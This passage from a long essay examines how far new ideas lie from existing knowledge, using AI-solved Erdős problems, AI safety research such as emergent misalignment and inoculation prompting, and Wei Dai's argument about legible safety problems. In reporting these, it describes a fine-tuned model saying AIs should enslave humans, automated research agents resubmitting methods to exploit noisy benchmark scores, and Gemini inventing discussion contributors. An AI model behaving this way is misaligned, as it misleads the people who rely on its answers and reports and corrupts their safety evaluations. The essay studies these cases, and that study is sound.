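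The disproof was 18 pages long, but its Lean translation took 1.2 million lines. This was mainly because the disproof cites a deep result that the Lean library didn't have, so the translators had to prove that result from the beginning. Disproving the conjecture was therefore within reach for people who knew the result, but far out of reach for everyone else.

Problem 571 seems to have needed a longer chain of reasoning. The problem is to determine which rates of growth are possible for the largest number of edges a graph can have without containing some given smaller graph. Mathematicians had already solved many special cases. Bloom expects it to take some time to properly understand Astra's proof and how much it draws on that earlier work.

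Even a short solution can be hard to find. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had discovered using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from its derivatives, is a non-zero constant. An explicit counterexample is a list of polynomials that a computer can check quickly. But there are infinitely many lists to try, and a nearly correct one gives little hint of how to fix it.

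It can also be unclear where a solution started. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the proposed solution. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied, according to 24tv.ua. If a model starts from someone else's idea, it covers less of the inferential distance than it appears to.

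### How many short solutions were left?

The attempts on whole lists had very different success rates:

| List | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, open Erdős problems | 700 | 4 or 5 new | under 1% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős statements in Lean | 353 | 9 | 3% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, integer sequences | about 500 | 44 | 9% |
| Bloom's list, one Astra attempt each | 68 | 2 | 3% |
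| Bloom's list, all Astra attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| Bloom's list, solved by anyone by 29 October | 68 | 17 | 25% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 claimed | 9% |

These rows aren't directly comparable because the systems, budgets and standards of proof were different. Announcements that don't list every problem attempted are even less useful. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In a lecture that summer, Tao made the same complaint about AI mathematics in general: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

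Even a complete record of failures gives only a lower bound on the number of short solutions, because a system can miss one that exists. Astra would probably have missed the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture if it had tried only once. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the problems that Astra never solved, or about three each. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of finding a short solution on each attempt, it will miss that solution in all three attempts about 30 percent of the time, and if the chance is one in twenty, 86 percent of the time.

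The First Proof project gives a rough idea of how often solvers miss short proofs. Mathematicians contributed problems that they had already solved with short, unpublished proofs. In the second round, the organisers tested four AI systems on ten such problems, and expert referees passed at least one solution for seven of them. None of the systems produced an accepted solution to the other three, even though those also had short proofs. Ten problems is a small sample, and newer systems might do better.

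Requiring proofs in Lean also hides some short solutions. A model may find a one-page argument but reach its spending limit while proving a standard theorem that Lean's library lacks.

In other ways, the success rates are too high. Some of the solutions are long, as the one to problem 571 seems to be, and shouldn't count. A mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean can make it easier than the original, so a program may solve the Lean version without solving the intended problem. The lower bound is reliable only if it is limited to solutions that someone has read and found to be short and relevant.

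For Bloom's 68 problems, that leaves the proofs of 126 and 548, and perhaps the disproof of 74, which he calls elementary but not short. Two or three out of 68 is 3 or 4 percent. If all the other solutions found by the end of October turned out to be short, except the one to problem 571, the figure would be 16 out of 68, or 24 percent. Bloom chose the 68 problems because they looked difficult.

The Erdős problems website listed 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025, of which 685 were open. By the beginning of September 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 652 were open. Assuming Bloom removed or reopened very few problems, at least 33 of the original 685 stopped being open in those ten months (5 percent), if all 112 additions were already solved when he added them, and at most 145 did (21 percent), if all the additions were open. People solved some of these problems without AI, and solutions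 to others were already in print, so only some of the solutions were ideas a short inferential distance away that everyone had missed.

No similar calculation gives an upper bound. Mathematicians can rarely prove that an open problem has no short solution, so any of the 51 problems that remained on Bloom's list could still have one.

Future counts may be harder to interpret, because mathematicians have begun to worry about sharing problems. In a passage that Willison quotes, Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He fears that people will stop telling each other about promising research directions.

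The lists also include only questions that someone has already asked. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, often finds it much harder to formulate a key lemma than to prove it. A system going through a list of open problems in 1991 would not have learned from it that the sensitivity conjecture was equivalent to its cube version, because Gotsman and Linial had not yet published the connection.

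## Which ideas in technical AI safety were near, and which were far?

In technical AI safety, researchers sometimes have to think of the question as well as the answer. Four lines of work show how much the inferential distance can vary. Two began with simple experiments on language models, and two are long mathematical projects.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a language model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. Each example was a request for code and an answer with a security flaw that the user wasn't told about. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such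 questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same flawed answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone had not caused the misalignment in the original experiment.

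Before the experiment, researchers already had almost everything they needed. A month earlier, an overlapping group had published a study showing that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could describe themselves as doing so. Researchers still had to ask such a model about something else, which anyone able to fine-tune a capable model could have done. OpenAI had let outside developers fine-tune GPT-4o since August 2024, so the experiment had been possible for about six months, or eighteen counting from the release of fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, on which the effect was weaker.

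Nobody reasoned their way to the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a later study of its causes, says that Betley's group discovered it by accident. Before publishing, the group showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans, these researchers found the real results highly surprising.

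That survey is better evidence than anyone's memory, because respondents did not know which results were real and so had less room for hindsight bias. But they were judging results that someone else had thought of, so the survey shows that the outcome was hard to predict without showing that the experiment was hard to think of or to do.

Once people knew about the effect, they soon found it elsewhere. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent after fine-tuning on narrow medical, financial and sports data. Harmless data can also produce the effect, though more weakly. *Position* (2026), a critical paper on this kind of research, describes models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic tastes, which gave misaligned answers 5.9 percent of the time, and on a taste for toilet humour, which did so 4.5 percent of the time.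 These are percentages of coherent answers, meaning those that a second model scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence. Coherent answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The two papers used different models and questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the results from harmless data make it harder to explain the effect as a model simply learning to be malicious.

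### Inoculation prompting

Betley's control experiment already suggested a remedy. If a request for insecure code stops the bad behaviour from spreading, researchers can add such a request on purpose. In October 2025 two groups published this as a training method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leave it out when the finished model is used.

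In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on a toy problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. Misaligned answers became much rarer with all three, and the models still learned the narrow task.

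They attribute this to the instruction making the examples less surprising, which leaves training less to change. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model chooses between two responses and gives probability *p* to the one in the training example. Gradient descent pushes the model towards that response with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. If the model would almost never write insecure code, *p* might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. If an instruction to write it raises *p* to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1.

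Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by teaching a model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and they could not fully explain why.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model only on cheating solutions to programming problems, which pass the one test shown in the prompt and fail on everything else. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after this training than before. They think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

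The method can be sensitive to wording. In another of their experiments, on a model that learned to agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well and "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked poorly. Researchers also have to know which behaviour they want to prevent. In addition, two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

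The two groups seem to have had the idea separately. Wichers and colleagues write that they "discovered" they were testing the same idea as Tan's group, and that Daniel Tan then suggested the name. But the groups were connected. Tan and one of his co-authors had worked on the original emergent misalignment paper, which Wichers's group cites as an earlier demonstration. Tan's group also thanks Samuel Marks, one of Wichers's co-authors, for discussions. That two groups started from the same result and reached the same method within eight months is good evidence that the method was near. The step was still a little harder than it looks, because it is counterintuitive to improve a model's behavior by telling it to misbehave.

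### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The rules of arithmetic determine whether a particular 500-digit number is prime, so such a reasoner would give the claim that it is prime a probability of 0 or 1. A person who hasn't had time to check can sensibly give it a probability in between. The problem of logical uncertainty is to work out which probabilities such a person should have, and how they should change with more time to think.

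In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a solution called logical induction. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 40 percent means anyone can buy or sell the share for 40 cents. If a statement and its negation both cost 40 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1 back.

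The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount of money. The criterion counts only traders whose strategies a computer can run reasonably quickly, because a trader without that limit could work out whether each statement is true before buying. Any pattern that a trader within the limit could spot must eventually show up in the prices, or the trader would keep making money from it.

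The authors also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion:

1. List every trading strategy of the permitted kind.
2. Stop each trader from losing more than a fixed budget.
3. Combine them all into one large trader, with less and less weight for those further down the list, so that its total risk stays limited. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined one could too.
4. Each day, set prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

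Step 4 is possible, even though the trader sees the prices before choosing what to buy, because its orders must change smoothly as prices change. Suppose there is only one statement. If the trader would buy at a low price and sell at a high one, there is some price in between at which it would do neither. If it would buy at every price, the reasoner can charge $1, which leaves the trader no profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result from the 1910s, extends this argument to many statements.

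Parts of this had long been available. Philosophers had used betting losses to justify the rules of probability since the 1930s. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed how to assign consistent probabilities to logical sentences, though only for a reasoner with unlimited logical ability. In 2005 the statisticians Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer used the trick in step 4 to make forecasts that a given gambler could not beat.

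The institute's researchers also had several partial solutions. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed an approach that computers could approximate. In 2015 Garrabrant and others published an algorithm that passed what they called the Benford test, which uses numbers far too large to compute. In many sequences of such numbers, about 30 percent should begin with the digit 1, so a good reasoner should give each number about a 30 percent chance of beginning with 1. In April 2016 the institute announced two papers that split logical uncertainty into two subproblems and solved them separately, and five months later logical induction solved both together.

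Few people could have taken these steps, because doing so required knowing mathematical logic and the theory of computation and caring about the problem. The algorithm came four years after Demski's proposal and fifty-two years after Gaifman's paper. It is much too slow to use, so its value is as a theory of what good reasoning would look like.

### Estimating behaviour without sampling it

Testing a model on sample inputs can miss rare failures. If a model would cause a disaster on one input in a billion, testers would need about a billion samples to expect to see it once. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate the rate of such failures by analysing the model's internal structure instead.

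*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by an ARC researcher, illustrates the difference with two ways of estimating an average. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds 520 with a score of +1 and 480 with −1, the usual estimate of the average score is 40/1,000, or 0.04. This assumes that the other billion numbers resemble the ones checked. ARC's kind of estimate starts by presuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The 40 extra points then affect only the numbers checked, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This is much closer to the true average, which is very near zero.

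The estimate would be badly wrong if the presumption were false. ARC's researchers expect that whenever such a presumption fails, some structure explains why, and that one could add that structure to the estimate as advice. They have not proved this.

The programme's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of model and any level of precision, some estimate of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random models of that type. ARC's best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network with several layers. The algorithm uses the network's weights to estimate its average output for random inputs drawn from a bell curve. It calculates the mean, variance and similar summaries of each layer's values from those of the layer before, and on average it is more efficient than sampling.

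A trained network isn't random, so ARC also needs a way to detect the structure that training adds. The researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and that it would be a serious warning sign if they kept failing to find good toy examples. ARC has only recently turned the problem of realistic inputs into definite technical questions, and has spent little time on how to specify the behaviour it wants. Work on detecting when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold, because nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture.

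The principle is only about a year old, but it grew out of ARC's earlier work on heuristic estimates. Different specialists could take some of the remaining steps in parallel. For example, ARC could ask one academic to extend the method to transformers, the networks behind current language models, and another to a problem from physics. Both academics can check each new estimate against sampling.

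### What the four cases have in common

| Line of work | Starting point | Steps added | Who could have taken them | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Models fine-tuned to write insecure code | Asking them about other subjects | Anyone able to fine-tune a capable model | 6 to 18 months |
| Inoculation prompting | The control experiment with requests for insecure code | Adding such requests on purpose | The same people | 8 months |
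| Logical induction | Betting arguments and several partial algorithms | The trading criterion and an algorithm that meets it | A few people trained in logic and computation | 4 to 52 years |
| ARC's programme | Heuristic estimates | Estimates for random networks, with several steps still missing | Specialists in each type of model | Unfinished |

In these cases the near ideas came quickly and the far ones slowly, as one would expect if distance determined discovery. But both near ideas depended on models that had only just become available for fine-tuning, so neither could have gone undiscovered for decades. Both could also be tested in days with an experiment that gives a numerical result, so we can't tell from these cases whether they came quickly because they were near or because they were easy to test. The cases also leave out any simple experiment that nobody has thought of yet.

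### Does alignment need a few great insights?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that people usually solve hard scientific problems through compelling insights. He thought that someone who has made a breakthrough, such as natural selection in biology, should be able to explain its key idea so that listeners quickly agree it would matter a great deal if true. He wanted people who propose alignment techniques to say which part addresses the main difficulty, and he thought many proposals had no such part.

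One critic, who was studying the history of alignment research, replied that Ngo's test is too strict for work in progress. The early history of any great theory includes steps that looked wrong or unimportant and that scientists later discarded. An insight also looks more compelling to people who already know the theory it led to. A researcher who applied the test early on might therefore abandon mistakes that would have led to the answer.

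Ngo largely accepted this. He said he mainly wanted researchers to distinguish between having an idea that might solve the problem and making little progress but seeing no better direction. He also pointed out that Darwin's and Einstein's insights took months or years of further work to become mature theories.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, objected that alignment is an engineering task. He argued that engineers achieved spaceflight, and went from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics, by improving and combining many components, so it would be a mistake to ask which component solved the hard part. Another reader hoped that practical experiments would make the problem clearer and the insights easier to find.

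Logical induction fits both Ngo's view and his critic's. Its criterion can be stated in one sentence and is immediately appealing, but researchers reached it after years of work on partial algorithms that they then no longer needed. Someone who judged the Benford test by Ngo's standard in 2015 might have dismissed it as a curiosity. Emergent misalignment fits the last reader's hope better, because the surprising data came first and researchers are still looking for the idea that explains it. None of the four has solved alignment, so we can't tell from them which kind of work eventually will.

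### Researchers that never get tired

If progress comes from many small steps, AI systems might be able to take many of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An earlier version had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

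The agents worked on ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and invented facts. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, testing them on a small language model and sharing their results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A method's score on a benchmark was how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so raising a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.7 closed a quarter of the gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

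For comparison, they paid 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents could test a method, see its score and improve it. This difference probably mattered a lot. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on the model's other abilities, but someone who could run the experiment might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

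The second reason is that the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed measurement error, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the method's true value on average. The agents sometimes tried to exploit the noise. Of the 39 methods that the researchers flagged for cheating, 26 were resubmissions made in the hope of a luckier score. The improvement wasn't all luck, because the leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

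The agents did about as well in thirty runs that started from a human idea as in thirty that didn't. In another test, on tricking a model into answering harmful requests, the researchers gave each of five agents a different human idea. The agents' methods were more varied than usual at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. This suggests the agents can find good starting points in the literature by themselves, though the human ideas drew on much of the same literature.

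Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They say the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Extra attempts that take little effort should help most in that situation.

### How new were the winning methods?

Most of the agents' methods were close to published ones. For flattery, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, a method that builds on a 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour one answer over another.

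The best human and automated methods for reducing deception shared a central idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked neutrally. Both cited earlier work on this kind of training. The human proposal concentrated on questions where the model gave in to pressure. The automated method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

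Chen and colleagues also had language models rate novelty from 1 to 100. Scores from 21 to 40 are for close variants or obvious combinations, and scores from 41 to 60 are for ideas that add something to known parts. The agents' winning method scored 39 for flattery and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. These differences are small enough to mean little, especially since language models gave the ratings.

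When the researchers let agents test only ideas that a judge found surprising, the winning scores rose to 64 and 66. In simulated conversations of one to five turns, the new method against power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the new method against flattery was worse. So the agents could reach more distant ideas when forced to, and at least one of those ideas was useful.

The agents' success depended on having several good tests. In one experiment, the researchers scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model is reading. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2 percent of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12 percent on a third. Before February 2025 there was no benchmark for emergent misalignment, so agents like these would have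 had no score to improve.

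## Why are short strategic arguments about AI safety found late?

A strategic argument is about which problems people should work on, and it has no benchmark. Betley's group could measure emergent misalignment as soon as they asked their model the right questions, but no experiment lasting a few days could show whether the AI safety field is working on the wrong things. Wei Dai's November 2025 argument is a good case because he described how he came to it, and many readers then disputed whether it was right and whether it was new.

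### Dai's argument, premise by premise

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it. It is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. The difference is one of degree, but in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* he treats it as all or nothing to keep the argument simple:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an advanced AI, or let others deploy it, while a problem they can see looks unsolved.
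2. They may well deploy it while problems they can't see remain unsolved.
3. So anyone who solves a problem that leaders can see brings deployment closer.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the other problems.
5. For someone who wants to reduce existential risk, work on highly legible problems therefore has low or even negative expected value.

The first two lines are premises about how leaders behave. Anyone who accepts them can follow the other three without special training. Many people in the field already thought that making AI more capable was harmful for the reason given in the last two lines, and Dai applied that reasoning to safety work.

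Dai also concluded that work on illegible problems is worth much more than equally tractable work on legible ones, because it doesn't hasten deployment. He argued that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He ranked this above trying to solve illegible problems directly, since companies are unlikely to use a solution to a problem they don't see.

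Suppose, for illustration, that leaders will deploy as soon as researchers solve the legible problems, which will take ten years, and that the illegible problems will take twelve. Some new researchers can speed up either kind of work by two years, or spend their time persuading leaders that the illegible problems are real:

| What the new researchers do | Legible problems solved | Illegible problems solved | Deployment | Too early by |
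|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 10 | 2 years |
| Speed up legible work | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 8 | 4 years |
| Speed up illegible work | Year 10 | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 years |
| Persuade leaders | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 years |

In the last row nobody solves anything sooner, but leaders wait two years longer.

### Do leaders wait?

Everything in the table depends on the first premise, which one reader called "the halt assumption". If leaders will instead deploy in year 8 whatever happens, persuading them achieves nothing, and the illegible problems will still be unsolved even if the new researchers speed up that work. Speeding up the legible work, the worst choice in the table, then becomes the best one, because the researchers will finish it just in time.

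The reader doubted the assumption because alignment problems were plainly unsolved in 2025 and leaders weren't stopping. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Someone else expected competition to push leaders to deploy a system even if they saw a 20 percent chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. Another commenter in the discussion on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* had the impression that companies held back only for faults that would hurt their public image.

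Dai replied that one could replace "legible safety problems" with the problems that are likely to delay deployment, and the conclusion would hold for those. His examples for most companies were an AI that says it wants humans to go extinct, or one that helps people build biological weapons on request. This change fixes the logic but limits the argument to problems that delay releases, and someone would have to find out how much safety work addresses those. The Pentagon contract doesn't settle that question, because one case of going ahead anyway is compatible with many delays elsewhere.

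The reader who questioned the halt assumption also said that leaders might tend to notice the problems that matter most. If so, Dai would be sending scarce researchers from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing". Like many others, the reader asked for concrete examples of illegible problems.

Dai had left them out on purpose. He expected most people to misunderstand a problem that seemed real to him but was illegible to them, or to deny it was one. But a few days later he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the danger that advanced AI will concentrate power by making it easier for large groups to coordinate, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. The last item is the problem of illegible problems itself. Dai wrote that it was hard not to feel "some hopelessness" about making all of these legible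 to the right people, even with the greatest plausible effort.

That admission weakens his practical advice. The bottom row of the table assumes that the new researchers can persuade leaders. If they probably can't, the comparison with ordinary safety work is much closer.

### When a legible problem comes first

In a footnote, Dai paraphrases a different objection from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The objection is that researchers must solve some more legible problems before they can solve less legible ones. They may need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones, so work on RLHF can build the knowledge and skills they will need.

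The wording is Dai's, and Christiano took no part in the discussion. When a participant asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to comment on the thread, the output included Christiano as a contributor. After a correction, the output contained an apology and further contributions that, according to the same participant, were also made up.

In the example with invented dates, suppose the illegible problems take twelve years because researchers must first spend ten on the legible ones and then two more. If new researchers cut the first stage to eight years, deployment comes in year 8 and the remaining solutions in year 10, so deployment is still two years too early. If the legible problems must be solved first, then, working on them doesn't cause the harm Dai describes, but it does some good only if it also shortens the second stage. Christiano's point about skills is a reason to think it would. Dai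 would dispute how strong the dependence is, and would ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that it would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Leaders can also come to understand a problem gradually. If they half understand it, researchers who try to solve it may also make it clearer to them, so the table's separate rows for solving and persuading would partly overlap.

### An argument of a suspicious kind

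One commenter distrusted the argument because it resembled many others in which someone proposes an obvious improvement, predicts that people will respond to it badly, and concludes that nobody should make the improvement. The commenter didn't fully endorse the usual answer to such arguments, that "good things are good", but said that the pattern set off "alarm bells".

The reply was that the case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if people deploy it too soon or fail to secure it, and its builders also say that good things are good. The commenter thought the two cases differed in degree, because capabilities research directly creates something dangerous, while safety research does harm only through other people's bad decisions.

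Distrust of this kind is a sensible way to filter arguments that nobody can test. A clever person can invent a harmful side effect for almost any good deed, and most of these effects will be small or imaginary. But the filter also delays correct arguments of this form. Someone who had Dai's idea in 2023 might have noticed that it fit the pattern and dropped the idea without telling anyone. Perceptron researchers ruled out smooth units in much the same way, but they could have discovered their mistake by running a program.

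The commenter already held a view close to Dai's conclusion, but because they thought solving legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. Their main example was RLHF, where a model that learns to please its raters may also learn to hide faults that they would mark down.

### Had someone already found it?

Dai suspected that someone had already made the argument explicitly in debates over whether work on RLHF had done more good than harm, and he asked for references. He thought his contribution was partly to generalise the idea and name it. The person who selected the post for LessWrong's curated list called it "a simple and obvious argument that I have never heard before", though they had heard similar considerations in conversations about whether to take a job at an AI company or work on a particular technique.

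A forum user called interstice thought people were already acting on the idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had moved towards public outreach, which can be described as making known problems legible to more people.

Another reader's reaction was essentially "duh". This reader saw the argument as an application of replaceability, a principle often discussed by effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to do good. The principle is that the value of doing a job is the difference between what happens if you do it and what happens if you don't. If someone else would have done it anyway, the difference is small.

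The same reader thought a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contained the core of Dai's logic. Shlegeris imagined a company about to deploy an AI powerful enough to transform the world, with less careful rivals not far behind. He asked what technical research he could do now to improve that company's alignment plan. The reader took this to mean that Shlegeris should look for problems that companies don't yet see but will see by the time they deploy. The reader conceded that this reading involved "quite a lot of my own interpretation".

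Even on that reading, the talk contains only part of Dai's argument. Replaceability explains why work on a legible problem might have low value, since the company would solve the problem anyway. To explain why the work might do harm, one also needs the claim that solving the problem brings deployment forward. The two men would also choose different problems. Shlegeris, as the reader understands him, wants to have solutions ready for problems that companies will eventually notice, while Dai is most worried about problems they won't notice.

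The reader had come closer to the harmful part in a private message from 2023. They suggested that some people try to align the current kind of AI because they expect companies to build it, and that treating this outcome as settled makes it more likely. The reasoning is different, but it also ends with safety work doing harm. Hindsight bias might have shaped the "duh", but it cannot have shaped the message, because the reader wrote it in 2023.

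The parts of the argument were circulating by 2023, and at least one person had written down a similar conclusion in private. By the time the post had more than 200 points from readers' votes, nobody had produced an earlier text with the whole argument. If some people had worked it out without publishing it, the field was slow to write the idea down but possibly not very slow to think of it.

Dai considers leaving the argument unstated "almost as bad as completely missing it". People who follow an unstated argument can't use it to persuade colleagues who are working on legible problems, and they may follow it badly. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concentrates too much on the danger that a misaligned AI will take over. If someone finds a way to align AI, the public will see no reason to keep waiting, even though other serious problems remain. Someone who had written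 out the five-line argument could have predicted this, because an alignment breakthrough is a case of solving a legible problem.

How long the delay was also depends on when one starts counting. Dai counts from the beginning of serious discussion of AI risk, but the argument had little practical use until companies had AI products whose visible faults could delay a release. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, in November 2022, three years before Dai's post. A thoughtful person could have worked out the argument much earlier, but had less reason to look for it.

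### All the pieces of grabby aliens

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, Anders Sandberg confirmed that he had narrowly missed the grabby aliens model: "I almost had the idea but didn't." Since 2016 he had been writing a book about what civilisations could achieve within the laws of physics. It has a chapter on alien intelligence, possible reasons nobody has seen any, and how civilisations might spread.

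The model itself comes from Robin Hanson and three co-authors, in *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* (2021). Its main argument is short:

1. Intelligent life probably requires several very unlikely evolutionary steps. If there are n of them, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that has had twice as long has 64 times the chance.
2. Intelligent life should therefore usually appear late. Stars will shine for trillions of years, but humans appeared within the first 14 billion, which seems puzzlingly early.
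3. Some civilisations expand rapidly, and no new civilisation can arise in the space they control.
4. New civilisations can therefore arise only before the expanding ones have filled the universe. Because of that deadline, it isn't surprising that humans appeared early.

Sandberg had written papers on the unlikely steps, and his chapter covered expansion, but he lacked the fourth line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explaining the idea to his readers in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, wrote that the qualitative points are "easy enough to explain in words". Hanson also developed the idea quickly. In *An Adventure* he dates the start of the work to 16 December, and he and his co-authors submitted the paper on 1 February, less than seven weeks later.

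Sandberg identified the pieces after Hanson had shown him how they fit together, so he may be overstating how close he was to the idea. His draft had reached 1,400 pages by the time of the interview, and before 2021 nothing singled out these few ideas as the ones to combine. Still, he is a much clearer case than Dai's readers of someone who knew the premises and missed the conclusion, because he says he didn't have the idea, while several of them thought they had.

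Hanson could also make calculations from his idea. His model has three parameters, and he and his co-authors could estimate each to within roughly a factor of four. Dai's argument depends on how much sooner leaders will deploy AI if a given problem is solved, which nobody knows how to estimate.

### Arguments that could reverse a plan

Dai then asked what other "crucial considerations" the field was missing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained the term in a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, as an argument that would overturn a plan or reverse a priority rather than just adjust it. One of his examples is whether to vote in a national election. You should vote, to help the better candidate win. A single vote is very unlikely to change the result, so your time is better spent on something else. But if it did change the result, it would affect millions of people, so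 perhaps you should vote after all. Each step reverses the previous conclusion, and someone who stops at any step may feel equally sure of the answer.

Suppose a plan looks good now, but k crucial considerations are undiscovered, and each independently has probability q of reversing the verdict. The plan will still look good once all k are found if an even number of them reverse the verdict, which has probability (1 + (1 − 2q)ᵏ)/2. If q is 0.3, that is 70 percent with one undiscovered consideration, 53 percent with three and 50.5 percent with five, so missing even a few can make the current verdict little better than a coin toss.

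A participant in the discussion concluded, roughly, that if people properly allow for what they have missed, they should consider themselves "clueless about AI risk interventions". The participant's idea of what people have missed included ordinary chains of cause and effect that nobody has thought through, as well as grand arguments.

Dai partly agreed, but thought that halting AI development was the plan least likely to go wrong for an unforeseen reason, because it changes the world least and its effects are therefore the easiest to predict. People could then look patiently for crucial considerations, and try to build advanced AI only once they seemed to have found the most important ones.

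One problem with that answer, raised by another reader, is that developers might reasonably judge holding back to be too risky. It is also unclear how anyone would know they had found most of the important considerations. Dai's five-line argument was missing from the written record for years without anyone noticing.

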